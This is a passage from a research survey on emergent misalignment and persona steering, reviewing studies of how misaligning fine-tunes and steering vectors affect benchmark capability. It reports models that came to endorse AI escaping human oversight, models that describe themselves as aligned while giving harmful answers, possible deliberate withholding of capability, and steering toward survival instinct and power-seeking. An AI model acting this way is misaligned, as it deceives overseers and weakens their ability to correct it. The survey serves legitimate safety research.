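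EMERGE responds to much of this critique, but its group isn't independent, since the same three researchers supervised both papers. Domingues and colleagues repeated their analysis with fifteen combinations of cut-offs, and no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. Their controls also stayed closer to zero than the odd datasets did. This may be because good answers to ordinary questions resemble a model's earlier training, whereas a dataset about excrement does not.

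Domingues and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that lost ability explains the shifts in behaviour. First, they correlated the change in capability with the shift in each of the four behaviours that judges score against a reference answer or known fact. The correlations were −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination. All four are negative, as they would be if lost ability caused the shifts, but even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Second, the harmful fine-tunes shifted by an average of 0.26 on these behaviours, compared with −0.02 for their controls. The researchers consider a capability difference of 1.5 points too small to explain that gap.

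The comparison with controls is more convincing than the correlation, because each fine-tune's capability score comes from a few hundred questions, and random error in those scores would weaken any correlation. The averages could also hide individual fine-tunes in which lost ability matters greatly, such as some trained on legal advice. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not fully rule out the problem.

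The behaviours that don't depend on knowledge are further evidence that even Ministral's misalignment is mostly real. Before training, it almost never agreed with statements such as those in favour of AI escaping human oversight, but afterwards it did so in 46% of its coherent responses. Forgetting facts would not cause this change. A general habit of agreeing with the user might, but Ministral also shifted by 0.64 on abusive content, where many prompts ask the model to write insults rather than agree with an opinion.

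EMERGE does not address whether the models gave wrong answers deliberately. Domingues and colleagues did not retest the models with an honest-expert prompt or after brief retraining, so the 10.6-point drop after legal training could mean that the models lost some capability or that they still had it but did not use it.

### Lost safety training as an explanation

Emergent misalignment might partly be a kind of forgetting, in which the model returns to its state before developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant, and the assistant fine-tuned on insecure code. The pretrained and misaligned versions gave similarly high probabilities to a response about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the assistant gave it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning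 erodes the assistant's alignment and lets older behaviour return.

EMERGE's capability scores limit this explanation. Assistants learn to follow instructions and to behave well during the same general stage of training. If narrow fine-tuning undid that whole stage, IFEval scores should have collapsed, but they hardly changed, so the erosion would have to be selective. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misaligned models do not simply revert to the pretrained model. On 320 questions about harmful topics, all seven misaligned models they tested had harmlessness scores that differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The scores for individual questions were still somewhat related, with an average correlation of 0.30.

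### Knowledge and coherence after training on insecure code

EMERGE's models have at most 70 billion parameters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested larger ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. GPT-4o then scored the models' responses to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence.

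| Model | Version | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Original | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| | Secure code | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| | Insecure code | 41.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 93.2 | 99.5 |
| | Secure code | 95.7 | 98.4 |
| | Insecure code | 67.7 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Original | 93.1 | 98.8 |
| | Secure code | 82.1 | 45.6 |
| | Insecure code | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Original | 88.8 | 96.7 |
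| | Secure code | 83.5 | 76.7 |
| | Insecure code | 53.5 | 42.5 |

All four models became misaligned, but none had a detectable loss on MMLU. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B each scored about 2.3 points lower, which is within the margin of error, and Qwen3.5-397B scored higher than before. Costa and Vicente asked 228 questions ten times each, so they could have missed a real loss of a few points. Every fine-tuned model gave a valid answer letter every time, so unreadable answers were not a source of error.

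Two of these models kept their MMLU scores while their average coherence fell to about 50 or below, so a coherence score is a poor substitute for a knowledge test. The results for Maiya and colleagues' misaligned Llama also suggest this.

The controls also help explain why coherence fell. Qwen3-235B became slightly less coherent after secure code than after insecure code, so the misaligned character cannot be the main cause. Fine-tuning on nothing but code seems to have disrupted ordinary conversation. DeepSeek-V3.1 was disrupted so severely that it answered most of the open-ended questions with code. Its coherence fell from 96.0 to 28.1 after secure code and to 7.4 after insecure code, and Costa and Vicente left it out of their main analysis. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, however, insecure code lowered coherence considerably more than secure code did, so some of the damage depends on the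 content. Domingues and colleagues do not report coherence for their controls, so the cause of the drops in EMERGE is unclear.

### Playing other characters

Playing a character on request is a capability that MMLU doesn't measure. Costa and Vicente asked their models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. The models rated each of 30 statements from 0 to 5, ten times per persona.

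The misaligned models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its responses before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The personas' average answers also moved further apart, by an average of 70% across the four models.

Their answers became less stable, too. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

R = 1 / σ

where σ is the average standard deviation of a model's repeated answers to the same question as the same persona. Robustness fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. If σ was 1 originally, these losses correspond to about 4 and 2.5, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. Large reversals were more specific to the misaligned models. GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question after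 insecure code, but for only 2 after secure code and none originally.

A questionnaire on the Big Five traits gave similar results for GPT-4o. Other harmful datasets had weaker effects. Training two Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice moved their personas apart by only 4% to 16% and reduced robustness by 38% to 47%. Training on good medical advice reduced robustness by 26%. These runs used a much lower learning rate, which may explain the weaker effects.

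Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a deterioration of whatever the model uses to represent different characters. They looked for it in Qwen3-235B by recording the residual stream for 1,000 personas and estimating how many directions the personas vary along. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower in the misaligned model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the misaligned model and the control differed by only half a percentage point. The comparison is based on one training run of each.

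The instability is good evidence of a degraded ability, since a model that gives opposite answers to the same question is not playing its persona consistently. GPT-4o could still follow the answer format. When the researchers replaced the questionnaire with a table in which it had to look up a number, it answered correctly all 300 times. The extreme answers are harder to interpret. They make the personas more different from one another, which looks more like exaggeration than collapse, and Costa and Vicente did not measure whether the answers suited each persona. A tour guide who strongly agrees that children should respect authority may be just as believable as one who slightly agrees.

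They also tested whether the misaligned models were just playing a villain. When the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B played toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. The misaligned versions, answering as themselves, kept those ratings high and raised most of the others, which an ordinary villain would not do. But the same pattern might come from a new habit of choosing high numbers, which would reveal little about the models' values.

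### Self-description and conduct

Some misaligned models describe themselves as harmless. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions ten times each, on topics such as discrimination and dangerous advice, and had GPT-4o mini judge the responses. They also gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

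| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful response in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice described themselves accurately, while the other three always chose the aligned description even though they often gave harmful responses. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent-persona" models and the second "inverted-persona" models. "Coherent" here refers to whether a model's self-description matches its behavior, not to the coherence score. The same two groups appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, although the differences were smaller.

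The groups also differed in whether they recognised their own responses. The researchers showed each Qwen model one of its own responses and an alternative, one harmful and the other harmless, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful responses 99% of the time. The model trained on insecure code picked its own very harmful responses only 14% of the time, but picked its own harmless ones 97% of the time. Each model seems to have chosen the response that fitted its description of itself.

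Weckauff and colleagues do not report capability scores, so it is unclear whether the models that misdescribed themselves had also lost other abilities. EMERGE allows a rough comparison, though it used different datasets. In EMERGE, training on wrong legal advice and training on wrong financial advice both lowered ARC-Challenge scores. In Weckauff and colleagues' experiment, models trained on one of these kinds of advice described themselves accurately, while models trained on the other did not. The comparison therefore gives no sign that accurate self-description goes with retained knowledge.

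These results also make self-report a poor test for gated capability. Asking a fine-tuned model whether it gives wrong answers on purpose would not reveal whether it still knows the right ones. The model trained on legal advice would probably say no because it describes itself as aligned, and the model trained on financial advice might say yes merely because that suits a misaligned character.

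## Persona vectors and steering limited to parts of the network or to some tokens

Researchers can limit steering to one layer, to a few attention heads, or to the tokens where it seems necessary. This can reduce the damage to other abilities. It can also leave the character barely present during a capability test, so a good score may be weak evidence of what the character can do.

### Extracting and applying a persona vector

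Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program developed an automated method for turning a short description of a trait into a persona vector. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) both use this method.

First, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair to encourage the trait and one to discourage it. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and instructions for a judge model that scores the trait from 0 to 100. The target model then answers 20 of the questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. The researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean for responses without the trait from the mean for responses with it. They do this at many layers, keep the vector from the layer where steering works best, and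 test it on the other 20 questions.

Panickssery and colleagues took their activations from a single answer letter. A persona vector is an average of activations over whole responses, so it reflects the model's writing style as well as its answers. Researchers apply it at the chosen layer like any other steering vector.

The same steering coefficient can change some traits much more than others. Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for both poles of the Big Five traits. A coefficient of 1 raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8, but raised the self-interest score only from 7.7 to 12.6. Even a coefficient of 2 raised self-interest to 20.8, and they attribute this weak effect to the model's safety training. A capability test of the model steered toward self-interest would therefore mostly have measured the original assistant's capabilities.

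### A test on newly learned facts

The developers of persona vectors later measured how much steering degrades a model that has just learned new facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, which Qwen2.5-7B should not have known, and rephrase each one as 20 short conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations raised its accuracy on reworded questions from about 6% to 93%.

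The researchers expected this training to make the model hallucinate, or make up facts, more readily. The model's earlier training supports neither new facts nor fabrications, so a model that learns to state new facts may also learn to state things it has no basis for.

Two remedies for hallucination learned in training were tried, both applied at every layer. The first steers the trained model away from hallucination while it answers. The second, preventative steering, adds the hallucination vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards hallucination during training, there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

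Steering during answering and preventative steering both brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Steering during answering needed a coefficient of 2.0, cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU accuracy. Preventative steering needed a coefficient of 1.25, left accuracy on the new facts at 79% and preserved MMLU accuracy. Because the hallucination scores were the same, the difference in accuracy does not come from one method removing more of the trait.

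The same weights scored 93% without the vector, so the steered model's 37% does not mean that the facts were missing from its weights. The vector may have disrupted retrieval, or it may have made the model too cautious to state facts it could retrieve, which would be gated knowledge. The drop on MMLU suggests some general disruption, though excessive caution could lower that score too. Counting "I don't know" answers would help separate the two explanations.

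Preventative steering probably preserved MMLU because the vector was absent during the test. The 14 points lost on the new facts must have another cause. The training may have stored the facts less firmly, or the model may retrieve them best with the vector present, as it was during training. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on correct medical answers and on its own responses, and preventative steering again had a negligible effect on MMLU.

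These experiments suppress a trait rather than induce one. They show that a model can become less prone to hallucination and keep its general knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge a model would keep if it were made to hallucinate or be malicious.

### Collapsing text and stable MMLU scores

Inducing a trait seems to damage a model's writing more than suppressing it does. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona they call "loser". Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they steered towards a trait than away from it.

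One of their examples is a question about recycling, with a system prompt that already called for humour. Without steering, the response scored 88 for humour and 78 for coherence. At a coefficient of 1, humour rose to 91 and coherence fell to 46. At a coefficient of 2, the response was mostly the word "like" and scored 69 for humour and 2 for coherence. Past a certain strength, steering therefore reduced humour as well as coherence.

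Except under hallucination steering, MMLU scores fell by no more than half a point, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but only at strengths above those where coherence first broke down.

This could mean that the models kept their knowledge while their writing deteriorated, as seems to have happened in some of Costa and Vicente's fine-tuned models. But the test may also have involved very little steering. Izawa and colleagues added the vector only to the tokens of the response. If they did the same on MMLU, a model that answers with a single letter would process the whole question unsteered and generate only a token or two with the vector added. On an open-ended question, the disturbance can build up over hundreds of tokens, because each strange word becomes part of the text the model continues.

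The stable scores are also hard to compare with the MMLU loss in the fact-learning test, because Izawa and colleagues steered one layer and the researchers in the fact-learning test steered every layer. The trait may matter too, since the fact-learning test used hallucination, the only trait for which Izawa and colleagues' scores were not stable.

### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream causes the damage, because a vector taken from this shared stream may include differences unrelated to the trait, and steering amplifies those too. They therefore looked for where the trait first enters the stream.

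Each transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block. The attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of several heads that work in parallel. Izawa and colleagues extracted persona vectors at the input and output of every block. In Qwen, the vector's direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when the attention block in layer 20 added its output, and then stayed nearly constant. In Llama, the sharp turn came at layer 14.

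They then scored each head i in that block by

sᵢ = uᵢ · u

where uᵢ is the head's own contribution to the persona vector and u is the persona vector of the whole attention block. The score is high if a head contributes a lot in the same direction as the block. Three heads in each model stood out across the traits, and Izawa and colleagues named them Style Modulation Heads. (For hallucination in Qwen, they steered three heads in layer 19 instead.)

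To test whether the heads matter, the researchers used system prompts to request each persona and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero, starting with those in layer 20 of Qwen. The personas became much weaker, while coherence and MMLU scores hardly changed. Removing random heads did not have this effect on the personas. So at least some of the heads that help express a persona can be removed without much effect on stored knowledge. However, removing a head's output is a different intervention from amplifying it.

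The researchers then compared steering these heads with steering the whole attention output or the residual stream. For each site, they tried a range of coefficients and calculated the average trait strength achievable while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this was 60.7 for the heads and 17.8 for the residual stream at the end of the layer. Steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, with each comparison covering either the induction or the suppression of one of six traits.

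The exceptions on Llama all involved inducing evil, sycophancy or hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention block scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the heads.

Results on the capability tests, MMLU and IFEval, were similarly split. Steering the heads preserved scores best when the researchers suppressed a trait or induced humour, passion or defeatism. When they induced the harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered scores less. The researchers go further in their appendix captions, where they write that both residual-stream sites did better than the heads on these tests when steering added a trait. The heads therefore have a clearer advantage in coherence than in knowledge or instruction following.

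Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction following. Another possibility is that safety training makes the harmful traits harder to induce, so producing them through three heads takes very strong steering. The researchers did need larger coefficients for the heads, up to 14 instead of 10, because the trait increased more slowly.

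The heads may also be harder to isolate in other models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, several attention layers contained such heads, so steering three heads in one layer may not capture the whole persona.

### Attention drawn away from the question

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives a more specific account of how steering can lower test scores. In an attention head, each token has a query vector q, and each token it can attend to has a key vector k. The score q · k / √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1.

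Luo and colleagues study query-space steering, which adds a vector λr to the queries, with λ as the steering coefficient. If this raised every score equally, the shares would stay the same. What matters is the change in the gap between the scores of any two tokens a and b:

change in gap = λ · r · (kₐ − k_b) / √d

Steering therefore shifts attention between tokens whenever r lines up with the difference between their keys.

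Models usually concentrate their attention on a few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from this "focus set" to less informative tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. One model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

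In that example, the steering impaired the model's use of the question, but not necessarily its arithmetic. The vector degrades the ability while it is active, but this loss is weak evidence about whether a power-seeking character is worse at maths.

To prevent all shifts in attention, the researchers removed the parts of r that lay along the main directions of variation among the keys. Test scores recovered, but most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes only the parts that most strongly shift attention between the focus set and the remaining tokens. It does this in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts and leaves the vectors in the other heads unchanged.

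To test this explanation, Luo and colleagues split the vectors in those 20% of heads into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness with each part, using only those heads.

| Vector added | Truthfulness score | Average of HellaSwag and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 |
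| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 |

The kept part produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the loss on the benchmarks. The last row controls for size by comparing the two parts at equal length. The removed part produced slightly less truthfulness than the kept part and more than seven times the benchmark loss, so a vector's direction can matter far more than its length.

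The explanation may not fully apply to persona vectors. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the attention queries, keys and values and the input to the feed-forward blocks at the same time. Shifts in attention could cause some of the resulting damage, but this experiment cannot show how much.

### The comparison with LoRA

Luo and colleagues also compared several steering methods with a LoRA adapter. The next table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the truthfulness score is from TruthfulQA. IFBench tests instruction following much as IFEval does.

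| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | IFBench | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| LoRA | 2.31 | 55.4 | 16.8 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 29.0 |
| Residual-stream steering | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Query-space steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

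SKOP produced more of both traits than LoRA and kept much higher scores on all four benchmarks. Query-space steering without SKOP's correction also produced stronger traits than LoRA, but it scored lower on all four benchmarks. Whether steering or fine-tuning preserves more ability can therefore depend on the version of steering.

The steering results without the correction are probably close to a worst case, because the researchers applied the vectors at every layer and chose each coefficient to maximise the trait, without limiting the loss of capability. Some of the losses may also come from missing answers, since another method in the comparison, which steers the input to the attention blocks, scored 15.8% on ARC-Challenge, well below chance.

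The LoRA result also looks unusually poor. The GSM8K score fell by 46 points, whereas Jain and colleagues' personality adapters changed it by at most 3 points on models of similar size. Luo and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on only the query and key matrices, and its benchmark scores fell steadily as they added training examples. They present it as a reference point, not an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning. A different training set or learning rate might have done much less harm.

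### PERSONA-FLOW and the absent character

Another way to limit damage is to steer only when the context requires it. In PERSONA-FLOW, the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues, the model reads its persona description and the user's message before each response, then predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each Big Five trait. The method drops any coefficient with an absolute value of 0.5 or less and steers the model with the sum of the remaining persona vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.

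This preserved scores on both of the benchmarks that the researchers used.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU with PERSONA-FLOW | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA with PERSONA-FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 70% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen model with 4 billion parameters | 66% | 67% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 53% | 53% |

But on MMLU, the predicted coefficients were close to zero, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the method added no vector for most questions and the original model answered them. The result shows that PERSONA-FLOW detects when a question does not call for a personality, but not that a model with a strong personality keeps its knowledge.

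A simple calculation shows how much such a result can hide. Suppose that steering is active on a share p of the questions and changes accuracy on those questions by D points. The overall score then changes by

p · D

If steering were active on 5% of the questions and lowered accuracy on them by 20 points, the overall score would fall by only 1 point, which is the change for Qwen2.5-7B. Steering may have been active on a smaller share of the questions, and a 1-point change could equally be noise, but the average score does not rule out a large loss of accuracy wherever the character is present.

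On Deng and colleagues' personality test, fixed persona vectors expressed the intended personas in Llama-3-8B almost as strongly as fine-tuning did, scoring 9.60 out of 10 against 9.61. The MMLU scores, however, are for PERSONA-FLOW, which was mostly inactive on MMLU. Together, the two results therefore don't show that steering can match the personality of a fine-tuned model without losing knowledge.

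Feng and colleagues compared the dialogue of steered and ordinary models in 800 scenarios, such as one with an overwhelmed food truck owner. Depending on the model, a judge preferred the steered responses in 74% to 92% of comparisons for expressing the right trait or emotion, and in 48% to 61% for depth and relevance of information. This suggests that the steered personality did not make responses noticeably less informative, but these dialogues do not test knowledge or reasoning as MMLU does.

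### Activation capping

Steering can also keep a model from leaving its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while they answered as themselves. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its default character.

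Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for the position along this axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the method replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

When h · v is above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. When h · v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Lu and colleagues applied this in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

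Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful help. Performance did not fall on IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro or EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ partly by how well they preserved performance on these same benchmarks, so the published settings may look slightly better than they would on new tests.

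Capping holds a model to the character it already has. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other well-defined tasks kept models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Exam questions are therefore among the prompts where a cap has the least to correct. The result is useful for safety, but it does not show how capable a model is once it has left its default character. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same four benchmarks while steering in the opposite direction, which made models more willing to take on other identities.

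### Steering selected tokens

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decided token by token whether to steer. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive towards distressed users, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. For each trait, they trained a simple classifier on activations from good and bad responses. The classifier gives a unit steering direction v and a boundary m between the two kinds of activation.

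The position of a token along the direction is ρ = h · v. Unlike uniform steering, the two selective methods leave a token alone if ρ is at or above m, and otherwise move it as follows:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves it to a fixed target far inside the good region, by adding (s − ρ)v, where s is the target.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary, by adding 2α(m − ρ)v.

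The table shows trait scores out of 100 under the harmful system prompts, and MMLU accuracy with the same steering settings.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

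StTP lost 16 points of MMLU under honesty steering, slightly more than uniform steering, although it is designed to steer only tokens that need correction. Herbster and colleagues found that many tokens in neutral text fall below the honesty boundary on Llama, so StTP steered ordinary exam questions as if they were dishonest. It also moved their activations far, because the target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. StMP barely moves a token that is just below the boundary, which helps explain its smaller loss. StTP preserved capability under honesty steering on Qwen3.6-27B, so the failure depends on where a model's neutral activations lie.

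An honest character has no motive to choose wrong answers, so the method very likely caused this loss. Therefore, neither PERSONA-FLOW nor StTP was a sound test of a character, because PERSONA-FLOW barely steered the exam questions and StTP steered them heavily for a reason unrelated to dishonesty.

Part of StMP's advantage may come from weaker steering. For both traits, the method with the highest trait score lost the most on MMLU, and the one with the lowest lost the least. With only three methods per trait, this is suggestive at most, but it leaves open whether StMP would still lose less on MMLU than the other methods at the same level of honesty.

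Herbster and colleagues also steered two impostors, who win by lying, towards honesty in the social deduction game Among Us. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The researchers attribute the change to honesty because, they say, these methods cause no measurable loss of capability. But StTP lowered this model's MMLU score, so some of its advantage over StMP may come from impostors playing worse.

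Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice until 40.7% of its responses were misaligned, then steered it with the honesty vector from the original model. StMP cut the misalignment rate to 20.8% and raised the model's score on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 46.2% to 74.6%. An honesty vector can therefore still work after fine-tuning has changed the weights. Researchers could use one to help identify gated capability by testing whether it restores the points a misaligned model has lost, for instance on ARC-Challenge after EMERGE's training on wrong legal advice. StMP would be the better choice for this test because it does less damage of its own.

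### Measuring the trait on the benchmark questions

Researchers usually measure a trait on one set of prompts and capability on another. The trait prompts are open-ended questions chosen to bring the character out, while the benchmark questions are neutral and can often be answered with a single letter. So a high trait score does not guarantee that the character was present during the benchmark.

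Which tokens are steered can make a large difference. When Herbster and colleagues applied uniform honesty steering to the response but not the prompt, honesty reached 38 instead of 75 at the same layer and coefficient. A study that steers the whole prompt in its trait test but only the answer in its capability test would be testing two rather different personas.

Checking for the trait in GSM8K and IFEval answers is straightforward because the model writes them out, and the judge that scores the trait elsewhere can score them too. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the power-seeking model with SKOP solved a maths problem correctly and still included power-seeking content. This one response shows that the trait and the ability can appear together, but not how often they do.

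A judge cannot score the persona from a single-letter MMLU answer. Researchers could ask for a short explanation with each answer, or keep the steering on and follow the exam question with an open-ended one. They could also measure how far the activations lie along the persona vector. They would need to measure this at a layer after the steered one, because adding αv raises the measurement at the steered layer whether or not it affects the model's behaviour. For adaptive methods, they should record how often and how strongly the method steered.

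With these measurements, a study could report accuracy separately for the questions on which the character appeared. The fair comparison is with the unsteered model's accuracy on the same questions, because the character may appear more often on some subjects, such as ethics or law, and those may be easier or harder than the rest of the test.

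## Steering under a fixed limit on capability loss

In most steering experiments, researchers choose a coefficient for the strength of the trait and measure the loss of capability afterwards. Raj fixed the permitted loss first, then looked for the strongest steering that stayed within it.

The experiment covers four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered each one towards and away from seven dispositions: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct (a preference for staying in operation), myopic reward (a preference for immediate rewards over long-term ones) and coordination with other AI systems. This gives 56 settings, one for each combination of model, disposition and direction.

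### The selection rule

Raj computed the vectors as Panickssery and colleagues did, from activations at the answer letter, and rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to the same length. Trait strength is the probability the model gives to the option showing the disposition, divided by the total probability it gives to both options. Raj chose the layer for each vector by this measure alone, then chose a coefficient between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.5.

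The choice of coefficient protects three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. For each coefficient α and benchmark k, Raj measured the change in accuracy and calculated its lower confidence bound Lₖ(α), a pessimistic estimate that allows for chance. The worst of the three bounds decides whether the coefficient is allowed:

C(α) = min over k of Lₖ(α)

α is allowed if C(α) ≥ −ε

Here ε is the permitted capability loss, set to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The rule picks the allowed coefficient that shifts the disposition furthest in the intended direction. Zero is always allowed, so the model stays unsteered if no other coefficient qualifies.

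Raj drew 10,000 random resamples of the benchmark questions, keeping each question's steered and unsteered answers together, and recalculated the change in accuracy each time. The bound is the lower end of the resulting 95% interval. Only questions that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other affect the bound.

Suppose that steering towards survival instinct makes 45 of the 1,500 MMLU questions go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The net loss is 15 questions, or 1 point. The standard error of the change is about

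√(45 + 30) / 1,500 = 0.58 points

so the bound is about −1.0 − 1.96 × 0.58 = −2.1 points. MMLU would allow this coefficient at a limit of 3 points but not at 1.

A coefficient can fail the 1-point limit without lowering the score. If 38 of 1,500 questions went from right to wrong and 38 went from wrong to right, the bound would still be about −1.1 points. A coefficient with no net loss meets the limit only if no more than about 58 of the 1,500 results change.

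After choosing a coefficient, Raj froze it and tested it on new questions. A setting passes this held-out test if the lower bound on the shift in disposition is above zero and the bound for each benchmark is still within the limit. The second test is necessary because the rule picks the strongest coefficient that qualifies, so it tends to pick some that qualified by luck.

### Results at each limit

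| Permitted loss | Settings left unsteered | Settings steered | Passed the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

As the worked case shows, the rule rejects coefficients whose capability loss is uncertain as well as those whose loss is clearly over the limit. Raj acknowledges that this may explain part of the result at 1 point, so that result does not show that steering usually causes a loss of more than a point. Larger benchmarks would allow a fairer test of such a strict limit.

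Steered settings shifted the disposition on new questions more often than they kept capability loss within the limit. With a limit of 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings shifted the disposition, but only 9 stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. With a limit of 3 points, 48 of 55 settings shifted the disposition and 44 stayed within the limit. Raising the limit from 3 to 5 points helped little, and 13 settings still failed.

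No model was clearly the most tolerant. Mistral passed in four of its five steered settings at the 1-point limit, but at 3 points it had the lowest pass rate (8 of 14), while Qwen had the highest (12 of 14). The benchmark closest to the limit was most often MMLU for Llama 3.1 but frequently HellaSwag for the other three models, so a study that limited losses only on MMLU might have allowed stronger steering in those three.

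The permitted steering had a modest effect. Across the 109 distinct combinations of vector, layer and coefficient that the rule selected, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12 points on new questions. The average was about 17 points for Llama 2 and 8 for Qwen. These are shifts in preference between two given answers, a smaller change than getting a model to act out a character throughout a conversation.

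### Losses on unprotected tests

Raj also tested the coefficients chosen at the 3-point limit on two tasks not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the loss permitted on the protected benchmarks. Perplexity on Wikipedia passages rose by 6.6%, which means the model gave the correct next token about 6% less probability on average.

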